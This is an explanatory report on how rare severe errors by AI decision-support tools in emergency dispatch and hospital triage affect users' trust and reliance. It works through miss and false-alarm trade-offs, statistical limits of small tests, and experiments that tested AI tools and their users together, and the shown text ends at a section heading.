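# How rare severe errors by AI decision-support tools affect trust in emergencies

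## What AI tools recommend in emergencies, and what it means to trust them

A decision-support tool is software that recommends an action or a classification but leaves the decision to a person. Emergency services have begun to build such tools with artificial intelligence (AI), often using models that learn from records of past calls and patients. For example, a man may call a dispatch centre because his wife feels weak and sick. The dispatcher enters his answers to a set of questions, and the software rates the call "not urgent". The dispatcher has seconds to accept the rating, which leaves the woman waiting behind other patients, or to overrule it and send an ambulance that someone else may need. The tool has been right on nearly every call the dispatcher can remember, but if it is wrong on this one, the woman may die before help arrives.

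Researchers have long studied how far people should trust such a recommendation and how a bad one affects their trust. This work began with autopilots and factory controllers and now includes AI.

### The tools and who decides

In the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland, nurses who answer emergency calls work through a structured interview on screen. Software with fixed rules then outputs a priority: an ambulance with lights and sirens, an ambulance without them, or a referral to other care. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) added a machine-learning model for cases where two or more lower-priority patients are waiting and a single ambulance becomes available. The model computed a risk score for each patient from the interview answers, the nurse's notes and details such as age. The screen marked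 the patient with the highest score, in red when the model's confidence was high and in orange when it was low. The ambulance dispatcher then conferred with the nurses and chose which patient would get the ambulance.

In 1,245 such situations, the screen showed or hid the mark at random. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3% of situations with the mark and 62.5% without it. The researchers judged sickness by the first vital signs measured afterwards and counted ties as correct. The gain is modest and statistically fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63), and the trial stopped short of its planned 1,500 situations.

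Copenhagen's emergency line has a tool that analyses calls as they happen for signs of cardiac arrest, so that the dispatcher can start instructing the caller in chest compressions sooner. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls there, and dispatchers recognise about 75% of them without the tool, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on whether clinical tools should give reasons for their output. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of machine-learning recognition with Copenhagen's dispatchers.

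There is still little evidence that AI tools improve emergency dispatch. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since January 2021. Eleven developed a model on past records, but none of those eleven tested it on independent data from elsewhere. Only two were randomised trials, and together they showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes.

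Emergency services have begun adopting AI before better evidence is available. Seattle's fire department has used it on live medical calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). A December 2026 survey of 740 emergency-communications professionals put the share of North American emergency call (911) centres using, piloting or evaluating AI at 42% (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). That figure includes centres that are only evaluating a tool, so the share in which dispatchers act on AI advice today is presumably a good deal lower. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

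Some of this software acts without a person deciding whether to follow its recommendation, so it is not decision support. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), applies the term "decision-support tool" to AI in 911 centres generally, but one of its examples is an AI assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, that processes up to 40% of calls to the administrative line. New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026).

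In hospitals, a triage tool uses an arriving patient's complaint and vital signs to propose an urgency level, which a nurse confirms or changes. The level typically comes from a scale such as South Korea's, whose top three of five levels are resuscitation, emergent and urgent. For patients already admitted, a deterioration alert computes a running score from their measurements and warns staff when the score crosses a threshold. A nurse or doctor then decides whether to go to the bedside.

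Evacuation tools recommend a route, an exit or clearing an area. An incident commander may decide for a whole district, but each driver and each person in a corridor still decides on the spot whether to follow the guidance. Hazard-warning tools turn sensor readings into alerts. CISA describes wildfire sensors that notify 911 staff of a possible fire and can attach thermal images, and audio detectors that notify them of possible gunshots. The staff then decide what help to send. When a warning goes to the public, each recipient decides alone how to respond.

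### Errors, trust and reliance

All these tools can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to identify a real emergency, such as rating a heart attack "not urgent". A false alarm is a warning of an emergency that doesn't exist, such as a cardiac-arrest alert for a man who has fainted and is already talking again. When a warning tool misses an emergency, it stays silent, so it gives nobody a reason to check.

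A severe error is a wrong recommendation that, if followed, can cause death, serious injury or comparable loss. The "not urgent" rating for the heart attack is a severe error even if the dispatcher overrules it and the patient lives. Misses are the obvious cases, but a false alarm can also be severe if it sends people out of a safe building and onto a burning road. Average accuracy is the share of all cases in which the recommendation is right, so it doesn't distinguish severe errors from minor ones. A tool that is right on 98 of 100 calls scores 98% whether the other two were sprained ankles rated too high or heart attacks rated too low.

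Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a tool when something is at stake, while reliance is the behaviour of following its recommendation. In *Trust in automation*, a review that researchers still use as a starting point, Lee and See (2004) distinguish the two because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. A dispatcher with three lines ringing may follow a rating she does not trust so that she can get to the next call. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the motives that shape reliance alongside trust.

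Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the tool can do. If a tool is dependable on chest pain but poor on small children, a well-calibrated dispatcher relies on it for chest pain and double-checks its advice about small children. A high or low trust score is therefore neither good nor bad on its own. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) observes that much research still measures trust with one general self-report, which cannot show whether the trust was deserved.

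Poor calibration leads people to follow wrong recommendations (over-reliance) or reject correct ones (under-reliance). Lee and See give an example of over-reliance in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. A nurse who dismisses a correct deterioration alert because the last few were false is under-relying on the tool.

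Automation bias and algorithm aversion both contribute to these mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following incorrect advice (errors of commission) and overlooking problems that the machine did not flag (errors of omission). A dispatcher who skips the question about breathing because no alert has appeared risks an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a less accurate human over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. A manager shows this aversion by switching off a tool after it misses one heart attack, even though the dispatchers miss more of them without it.

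### The loop between trust and use

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. A dispatcher in her first weeks with a new tool sees some of its ratings, learns what happened to some of the patients and hears colleagues talk, and from this she forms beliefs about what the tool can do. Those beliefs influence her trust. Her trust, workload, sense of the risk and confidence in her own judgement together shape whether she intends to follow the next rating, though time pressure may keep her from acting on that intention. What she does then determines what she sees of the tool's performance, and she updates her beliefs accordingly.

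Small differences in initial trust can grow. People seldom use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to rise. People monitor a trusted system less often, and their trust may keep rising despite occasional faults. One operator may therefore end up leaving everything to the machine while another, who began only slightly more sceptical, does everything by hand.

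When people can easily see a failure, their trust adjusts fairly well. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator in which the automated car twice swerved hard towards the neighbouring lane, for about 20 seconds. The drivers rated their trust aloud from 1 to 7, eight times during the drive. Trust dropped immediately and recovered fully over time. However, all of these drivers saw the failure and could watch the car return to normal.

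When severe errors are rare, most users can't learn about them from their own experience. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool makes one severe error in 20,000 ratings and that each dispatcher handles 2,000 ratings a year. About 90% of dispatchers will have met no severe error after one year, and about 60% will have met none after five. A dispatcher who meets one in the first year will have seen a rate of 1 in 2,000, ten times the true figure. Individual experience is therefore a poor guide to the error rate, whether or not it includes an error. A centre with 30 such dispatchers would meet about three severe errors a year, so the organisation could learn what individual dispatchers cannot, provided somebody collects the cases. Otherwise, most users will hear of a severe error from a colleague or the news. Lee and See's model also includes reputation and gossip as sources of beliefs.

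When a dispatcher rejects a tool's advice, the chance of finding out whether it was right depends on what the tool advised. If she overrules a "not urgent" rating and sends an ambulance, the crew examines the patient, so there is at least some evidence about the rating. If she rejects an "urgent" rating and refers the caller to a clinic, no crew goes, and she may never learn that the tool was right unless the caller rings back. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dependence" for the position of users who cannot verify a system's output and have to judge it by what they can observe, including how the system communicates. If dispatchers don't learn which ratings were correct, they could come to trust the tool for its confident display instead of its accuracy.

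### What emergencies add

Much of the early evidence on this loop came from simulated process plants, where an operator could make a mistake, watch the result and adjust. Lee and See mention operators who deliberately accepted worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaved. A dispatcher cannot experiment this way on live calls, because a patient cannot recover the minutes lost to a wrong rating.

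There is also no time to get a second opinion on a cardiac arrest alert, because survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 US ambulance clinicians, cites earlier experiments on how time pressure affects reliance on AI. People who had little time to observe before working with an AI relied more on its suggestions, while those who had enough time to decide after receiving a suggestion evaluated it better and followed it less blindly. The paper also cites a simulated cardiac case in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall and overall performance declined. Stress probably also makes crews worse at checking an AI's recommendations, unless they have rehearsed doing so.

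A large fire or flood may be unlike anything in the tool's training data or the staff's experience. The tool can then be least reliable when its users are least able to notice its errors. Lee and See report a study in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of the way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Finding a street is quite different from commanding an emergency response, but if the pattern carries over, people in an unfamiliar situation may keep following a tool after an error that would have deterred them in a familiar one.

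Finally, dispatchers get feedback late or not at all, because their part ends when the ambulance crew or another service takes over, and someone else records the outcome. Even Spangler and colleagues, a research team, had to leave one of their two centres out of an analysis because of technical difficulties in gathering hospital outcomes.

Suppose the woman with the "not urgent" rating was having a heart attack, the dispatcher followed the rating, and the whole centre knows by the next morning. How much this error should count against the tool depends on how often the tool errs, what dispatchers would have missed without it, and whether the error was bad luck or the sign of a blind spot, a kind of case in which the tool fails systematically. How much the error actually affects the next shift's trust in the tool is a separate question about behaviour, which requires experiments with real people.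 A centre that confuses the two questions may drop a tool that was saving lives, or keep one whose first known failure was a sign of more to come.

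## Reading an accuracy figure when the worst errors are rare

A dispatch centre choosing a triage tool is likely to see its average accuracy first. Suppose the centre takes 10,000 calls, of which 500 are life-threatening. The tool misses 40 of those 500 and raises 190 false alarms among the other 9,500. It is wrong 230 times, so its average accuracy is 97.7%. Without the tool, the centre's staff miss 25 life-threatening calls and raise 950 false alarms. They are wrong 975 times, so their average accuracy is 90.25%.

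| | Misses (of 500) | False alarms (of 9,500) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 40 | 190 | 97.7% |
| Staff alone | 25 | 950 | 90.25% |
| Rating every call "not urgent" | 500 | 0 | 95% |

The tool is much more accurate than the staff, but each of its misses is a severe error, and it makes 15 more of these than the staff do. Software that rated every call "not urgent" would be useless, but it would also be more accurate than the staff because it would be right about the 95% of calls that are not emergencies.

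Average accuracy also changes with the mix of cases in the test. The tool in the example recognises 92% of emergencies and correctly clears 98% of other calls, while the staff manage 95% and 90%. If half the calls in a test set were emergencies, the tool would score 95% and the staff 92.5%, although their accuracy on each type of call would be unchanged. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy for six chatbots, but half of its 50 written cases needed immediate emergency care. The chatbots would probably score differently on a phone line where one call in 20 is urgent.

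### The cost ratio

To choose between the tool and the staff, the centre has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one miss does as much harm as c false alarms, the tool's errors do as much harm as 40c + 190 false alarms, and the staff's errors as much as 25c + 950. These are equal when 15c = 760, or c is about 51. The centre therefore does better with the tool if a miss does less harm than about 51 false alarms, and with the less accurate staff if it does more.

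The ratio c also determines how likely an emergency must be before an ambulance is worth sending. Let p be the probability that a caller is in danger. Measured in false alarms, the expected harm is 1 − p if an ambulance is sent and p × c if it isn't. Sending one is therefore better whenever p is above 1/(1 + c).

| c | Risk above which to send an ambulance | Cost of the tool's errors | Cost of the staff's errors |
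|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 350 | 1,050 |
| 19 | 5% | 950 | 1,425 |
| 51 | 1.9% | 2,230 | 2,225 |
| 99 | 1% | 4,150 | 3,425 |

Medical statisticians use this link in decision curve analysis, a way of comparing tests by their consequences. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* translates a 5% threshold into a ratio of 19.

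The method ranks tests by net benefit, which is the share of all patients who are true positives minus 1/c times the share who are false positives. At c = 19, the tool's net benefit is 0.045 and the staff's is 0.0425. The staff rank higher when c is above 51, the same break-even as before.

### Who sets the ratio, and why people disagree

An emergency service's rules imply a value of c, even if the service never writes one down. Trauma systems, for example, commonly aim to rate no more than about 5% of severely injured patients too low (under-triage), and in return they accept rating 25% to 35% too high (over-triage). In the 10,000-call example, a 5% limit would allow 25 misses. The staff meet that limit exactly, but the tool exceeds it with 40. A medical director who rejects the tool for that reason accepts 760 extra false alarms to avoid 15 misses, and so behaves as if c were at least 51.

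A health ministry can instead start from what it would spend to prevent a death. US federal agencies use values of roughly $10 million or more. Suppose a needless emergency response costs $2,000 and one miss in 20 leads to a death that a prompt ambulance would have prevented. At $10 million per death, and counting only deaths, a miss costs $500,000 on average, so c is 250 and the staff are the better choice. If only one miss in 200 leads to such a death, c is 25 and the centre should use the tool. The choice depends on how often a miss leads to a preventable death, which a dispatch centre can hardly estimate without hospital records.

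Researchers can also ask people for their preferences, as with the biopsy, but the answers are likely to depend on whom they ask. A needless ambulance does little harm to a caller with chest pain, but it may seriously harm another patient who waits longer because of it.

Much of the disagreement over c comes from that other patient. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* states that over-triage diverts scarce resources and can worsen crowding in emergency departments, which is associated with worse outcomes. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of English call handlers, concludes that adding trigger terms to the cardiac-arrest protocol would increase false dispatches and harm the ambulance service's overall performance. If false alarms sometimes lead to deaths too, c is lower than a comparison of one death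 with one wasted journey would suggest.

The harm from a false alarm also grows with demand. On a quiet night a needless dispatch wastes fuel and an hour of a crew's time, but during a flood it may take the last free ambulance. A single value of c is therefore an approximation. Greater demand lowers c, but blame probably gives people who have to answer for misses a personal reason to favour a high one, because an investigator can trace a death to a missed call much more easily than to a false alarm that delayed an ambulance elsewhere.

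### Whether a heavy weight on misses is just fear

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for the common tendency to focus on how bad a frightening outcome is and largely ignore how unlikely it is. A critic could say that a manager who turns down a 97.7% accurate tool shows this tendency, picturing the 40 missed patients and forgetting the 9,770 correct ratings.

The comparison does account for probability, because it multiplies the harm from each kind of error by how often that error happens. It includes c only because the two kinds do different amounts of harm. Choosing by average accuracy is not neutral, because it amounts to setting c at 1, which treats both kinds as equally harmful.

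Fear can still influence the choice of c, and changing the frequencies is one way to detect it. If the tool missed 26 calls instead of 40, rejecting it would mean accepting 760 extra false alarms to prevent a single miss. A manager who objected just as strongly would be reacting to the tool missing any emergencies, however few.

Another check is to apply the same c to other decisions. The centre could avoid every miss by sending an ambulance with lights and sirens to all 10,000 callers, but this would cause 9,500 false alarms. Compared with relying on the staff, that adds 8,550 false alarms and prevents 25 misses, or 342 extra false alarms for each miss prevented. Anyone who puts c above 342 should want to abolish triage. Unequal harm can justify preferring the less accurate staff for any c between 51 and 342, but not the claim that no number of false alarms could outweigh a miss.

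### Misses and false alarms in real tools

Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest tool has the opposite profile to the tool in the example. In the trial by Blomberg and colleagues, it processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 cardiac arrests. It detected 85.0% of the arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, but correctly cleared 97.4% of the other calls, compared with 99.6% for the dispatchers. At those rates, the tool missed about 167 arrests and raised about 4,370 false alarms, while the dispatchers missed about 250 and raised about 670. The tool's overall accuracy was about 97.3%, lower than the dispatchers' 99.5% and the 99.3% that software would have reached by never raising an alarm.

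If the tool had replaced the dispatchers' judgement, there would have been about 44 false alarms for each additional arrest it found. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had instead kept using their own judgement and also heeded every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or only about 28 for each additional arrest. In practice, showing dispatchers the alerts did not significantly increase recognition. The 85.0% figure also excludes a quarter of the calls the service received, because the tool was down at the time. If arrests were equally common in those calls, the tool flagged only about 64% of all arrests.

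Whether such a tool misses fewer cardiac arrests than dispatchers do depends on how many the dispatchers recognise. In *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls*, a review of earlier studies, dispatchers recognised a median of 73.9% of arrests, with a range of 14.1% to 96.9%.

One model in the review by Lee and colleagues resembles the example. Wang and colleagues' call-triage model triaged 60.8% of calls correctly, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. It over-triaged fewer calls than the specialists (31.1% against 45.7%) but under-triaged slightly more (8.1% against 6.7%). If all errors in the same direction are equally bad, the specialists do better when one under-triaged call is worse than about 10 over-triaged ones.

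In modelling of hospital triage, the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms looks more favourable. *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms* (Yesil, 2026) summarises *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a systematic review of 27 studies. The review's modelling suggests that AI would prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits and add 45 to 120 false alarms. At worst, those figures mean 10 additional false alarms for each missed case prevented. But the results varied widely between sites, and researchers had not tested most of the models on independent groups of patients.

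General-purpose chatbots can err in opposite directions on the same patients. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven chatbots the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki and compared their predictions of who needed admission with the physicians' decisions. ChatGPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom physicians admitted, though it correctly predicted that about 85% of the others did not need admission. Qwen 3 identified about 79% of the admitted patients but only about 57% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% of the admitted patients and 76% of the others.

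Claude Sonnet 4 was also the best at choosing a department, but it did badly on the shock room, one of the categories defined by severity. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.185 for the shock room and 0.872 for ophthalmology. Newer models have replaced these 2025 versions, and admission is only a rough proxy for an emergency, but a hospital comparing today's models would need the same breakdown.

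Studies also differ in what they count as a miss. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The 2% may reflect a stricter definition that counted only harmful cases. In another of the studies, the tool under-triaged 14 of 126 patients (11%), but none of the 14 had life-threatening symptoms, so that rate included no known severe errors.

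The most widely reported recent figure is for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched to the public in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that people could safely monitor at home.

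The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses, all about just two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In several of the asthma responses, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the test results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. None of its 128 responses to additional cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta under-triaged the patient. This pattern suggests that the tool may have trouble with emergencies that are still developing, rather than a general tendency to miss half of all emergencies.

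OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse Today. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 cases through six other models and varied the wording and answer format. On the four write-ups of the two emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time when they saw the original wording and had to choose a lettered answer. When the cases were rewritten as a patient might describe them and the models could answer freely, the rate was 50%. With the rewritten cases and lettered answers, it was 21%. Every free-text "miss" was advice to get care the same day, which was scored as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". When a buyer compares two published miss rates, the difference may therefore come from the answer formats.

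A tool's stated confidence may not help users spot its misses. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and expressed high confidence every time, as they did in 95.6% of their ratings overall.

### How little a clean test rules out

Severe errors are hard to measure because test sets contain few emergencies. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared a model trained on Arabic calls with one trained on English translations of the same calls. Of the 60 test calls, 18 were high-risk. The English model missed 2 of the 18 and raised 6 false alarms, while the Arabic model missed 6 and raised 3. Their average accuracies were almost the same, at 86.7% and 85.0%. With only 18 high-risk calls, each miss changes the detection rate by more than five percentage points, and the study could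 not establish a difference between the two models.

A tool that misses no emergencies in testing may still miss some in use. If it misses a share p of emergencies, it catches all of n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate reasonably consistent with a clean record. The bound is close to 3/n once n is above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 emergencies without a miss, it is 1%. The tool may be much better than that, but the test is too small to show it. In the 10,000-call example, a 1% miss rate would mean five missed emergencies.

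Only emergencies count towards n. If one call in 20 is an emergency, testers need about 6,000 calls to collect 300 emergencies, and about 60,000 to collect the 3,000 that would lower the bound to 0.1%. Cardiac arrests are even rarer. The Copenhagen trial took 16 months to collect 1,110 of them, so at that rate even a flawless tool would have needed more than three and a half years of testing to reach 3,000.

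The cases must also be independent. ChatGPT Health had no misses in 128 responses, which gives a bound of 2.3% under the formula. But those responses came from only eight write-ups, each presented in 16 versions. If the version hardly affects the answer, n is effectively 8, and the exact bound is 31%.

Finally, the bound applies only to calls like those in the test, and a crisis may bring different ones. Calls can change from year to year even in an ordinary dispatch service. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (2026) describes a model trained on emergency records from Nanning, China, for 2021 to 2024 and tested on records for 2025. The share of patients with critical outcomes fell from 35.3% to 24.2%, but their ages and main complaints barely changed, so a service that monitored only ages and complaints would have missed the drop.

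A change in the mix of calls does the most damage when it brings more of the cases that a tool tends to miss. A later analysis of the Copenhagen tool, which Lee and colleagues summarise, found that its misses often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. Suppose that 50 of the 500 emergencies in the 10,000-call example involve a language barrier, and that the tool misses 22 of those and 18 of the other 450. If a fire in a tourist district raises the number with a language barrier to 250 of the 500, and the miss rate for each group stays the same, the tool misses 120 emergencies instead of 40. If the staff still miss only 25, and the number of false alarms from the staff and from the tool stays the same, the break-even falls from 51 to 8.

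## Testing the tool and its users together before a crisis

A miss by the tool harms a patient only if the dispatcher follows it. In the 10,000-call example, the tool misses 40 of the 500 emergencies, and the staff working alone miss 25. If dispatchers using the tool notice 15 of its 40 misses, and never overrule a correct "urgent" rating, they also miss 25. If they notice none, the centre misses 15 more emergencies than it did without the tool. The centre can't predict which will happen from separate accuracy figures for the tool and the staff, so it has to watch dispatchers use the tool, including on cases the tool gets badly wrong, and compare their judgements with the ones they make unaided.

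### An experiment with nurses

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers in Ohio, published one of the largest experiments of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant saw vital signs, laboratory results and patient details for 10 historical intensive-care cases, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

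Participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, a red bar showing the AI's estimate of the patient's chance of needing emergency care, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or both. The AI's estimates ranged from accurate to badly misleading.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Suppose that, unaided, participants rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients on average, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points, and a 100% decline closes it completely. After a 120% decline, they worry slightly more about the patients who are safe than about those in danger.

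Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. Participants followed a wrong prediction even when the highlighted data did not support it. Rayo said the red bar "swept everything else away".

The researchers argue for joint testing because nurses consistently got easy cases wrong when the algorithm's predictions were misleading. Separate tests would have shown that the algorithm struggled with some cases that unaided nurses handled easily, so a hospital might have expected the nurses to overrule it there. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the researchers concluded that evaluations must, at minimum, test people and AI together and cover the full range of the AI's performance, from strong to weak. In their own article, they also warn against simply patching each failure a test uncovers,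 because every test misses some failures and a patch can introduce new ones. They would focus on helping users notice and recover from failures.

The experiment does not show how often misleading predictions occur in practice. If every prediction either improved performance by 60% or worsened it by 110%, the AI would help on average as long as fewer than about 35% of predictions were misleading. A hospital could therefore measure a substantial average gain from a tool that severely worsens nurses' performance on one patient in ten. The results are also weak evidence about experienced staff, since only 12 participants were licensed nurses, and participants rated their concern on a screen rather than deciding whether to go to the bedside.

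Wrong advice does not always do this much damage. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people's answers with and without AI on 122 items where human judgement was most needed. One form of assistance raised accuracy well above the unaided level on the 46 items the AI got right, but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it got wrong. Because the harm from bad advice varies, a centre can't rely on a general figure and needs to test its own tool with its own staff.

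### Setting up a test

The centre first has to find cases that the tool gets wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent deployment, in which the tool runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. The centre can later compare the tool's ratings with what happened to the patients, and use the worst mistakes in the test alongside mediocre and good recommendations. The test should take place in a simulator. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, keeps the tool out of live ambulance operations and measures users' workload and how long they take to recognise a problem and to act.

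One way to obtain judgements with and without the tool is to have each dispatcher judge a case alone, then see the recommendation and revise the judgement. Of the 22 studies of reliance on AI reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this sequence. It shows which judgements the advice changed. But it also makes people think before they see the advice, and the review lists such "cognitive forcing" among the measures that improve reliance. A test run this way could therefore make dispatchers look more careful than they are when the recommendation appears immediately.

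Alternatively, a centre can show the recommendation to a random half of its dispatchers and hide it from the rest. This is closer to ordinary use, but it measures only the average effect on each case. A centre whose software displays the recommendation immediately should probably run at least part of its test this way.

### What to count

Two rates describe how people respond to advice:

- **Over-reliance rate:** the number of wrong recommendations that users follow, divided by the number of wrong recommendations.
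- **Under-reliance rate:** the number of right recommendations that users reject, divided by the number of right recommendations.

Many studies instead report the agreement rate, the share of all recommendations that users follow. This rate can look reassuring even when users follow most of the tool's severe errors. Suppose a test has 200 cases, and the tool is right on 190 of them. Users follow 180 of the right recommendations and 6 of the 10 wrong ones, including 3 of the 4 severe errors, in which the tool rated an emergency "not urgent". The agreement rate is 186 out of 200, or 93%, which seems well matched to the tool's 95% accuracy. The under-reliance rate is 5% (10 of 190), but the over-reliance rate is 60%, and for severe errors it is 75%.

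Recording first judgements shows how much of this the tool caused. The next table adds first judgements, assuming each case has only two possible answers.

| | Cases | Right before seeing the advice | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 190 | 160 | 180 |
| Tool wrong, not severe | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Tool wrong, severe | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 168 | 184 |

The tool raises users' accuracy from 84% to 92%. On the four severe errors, however, it turns two correct judgements into missed emergencies.

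Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use only cases where the advice could have made a difference. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer after starting out wrong when the tool is right. Here that is 20 of 30, or 67%, if nobody abandoned a correct first judgement when the tool agreed with it. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps a right answer when the tool is wrong. Here that is 4 of 8, or 50%, if the four right answers in those rows all came from people who kept their first judgement. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the tool agreed from the start, because agreement there doesn't show that the person assessed the advice.

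A high over-reliance rate is not enough reason to reject a tool. In 30 cases, users started out wrong and the tool was right. Suppose 6 of these were emergencies and the tool's advice corrected users in 5 of them. Users would then have missed 7 emergencies before seeing the advice and 4 afterwards. The centre would be better off with the tool, and would benefit further if its dispatchers could learn to catch the three severe errors they followed.

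Reliance should also vary with the type of case. Suppose the 200 cases include 150 adults and 50 small children, and the tool is right on 148 of the adults and 42 of the children. If users follow its recommendations for 140 adults and 46 children, they rely on it almost equally for both groups (93% and 92%), even though it is wrong on one adult in 75 and about one child in six. Their overall agreement rate would not show this. The centre can ask users how often they think the tool is right for each group and compare their answers with the actual 99% and 84%.

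Four severe errors are too few for a precise estimate of how often users follow them. If users followed 3 of the 4, the 95% confidence interval would be 19% to 99%, even if the errors were independent. Following 30 of 40 would narrow it to about 59% to 87%. As with ChatGPT Health's 128 responses, collecting more answers about the same few cases would not make up for the small number of cases.

### Reported trust and actual behaviour

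A trust questionnaire is much cheaper than a simulation, but it may not show how many of a tool's errors dispatchers would catch. Such questionnaires typically average people's agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with statements like "I trust the Recommender", an item from *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 193 participants chose uninhabited vehicles for missions with the help of a decision aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Average trust was 2.30 with the less reliable aid and 3.14 with the more reliable one, so the ratings did reflect how good the aid was. But the two groups did not differ significantly overall in the share of wrong plans they rejected.

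Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) conclude in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that when people report less trust in AI, their reliance on it often does not fall to match. Only one of the six studies they reviewed, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately introduced AI errors and tracked what people did next. In that experiment, trust fell modestly, reliance fell less, and people kept following bad advice. Another study varied the risk instead of the errors, and again stated trust changed more than behaviour. This is weak support for a general rule, but it is enough to show that a drop in trust scores is poor evidence that dispatchers have become more careful.

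Fike and colleagues recommend recording acceptances, overrides and decision times over repeated use. They also note that none of the six studies checked calibration the way weather forecasters do. For a triage tool, this would mean asking dispatchers to state the probability that each rating is right. If they say "90%" for 100 ratings, about 90 of those should be right.

Raees and Papangelis likewise want researchers to agree on measures that separate right advice from wrong. Sixteen of the 22 studies they reviewed reported the accuracy of final decisions, but only 13 reported over-reliance and 8 under-reliance. Twenty used lay participants, often on unfamiliar tasks, so even well-measured results may not apply to dispatchers.

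### How accurate the tool needs to be

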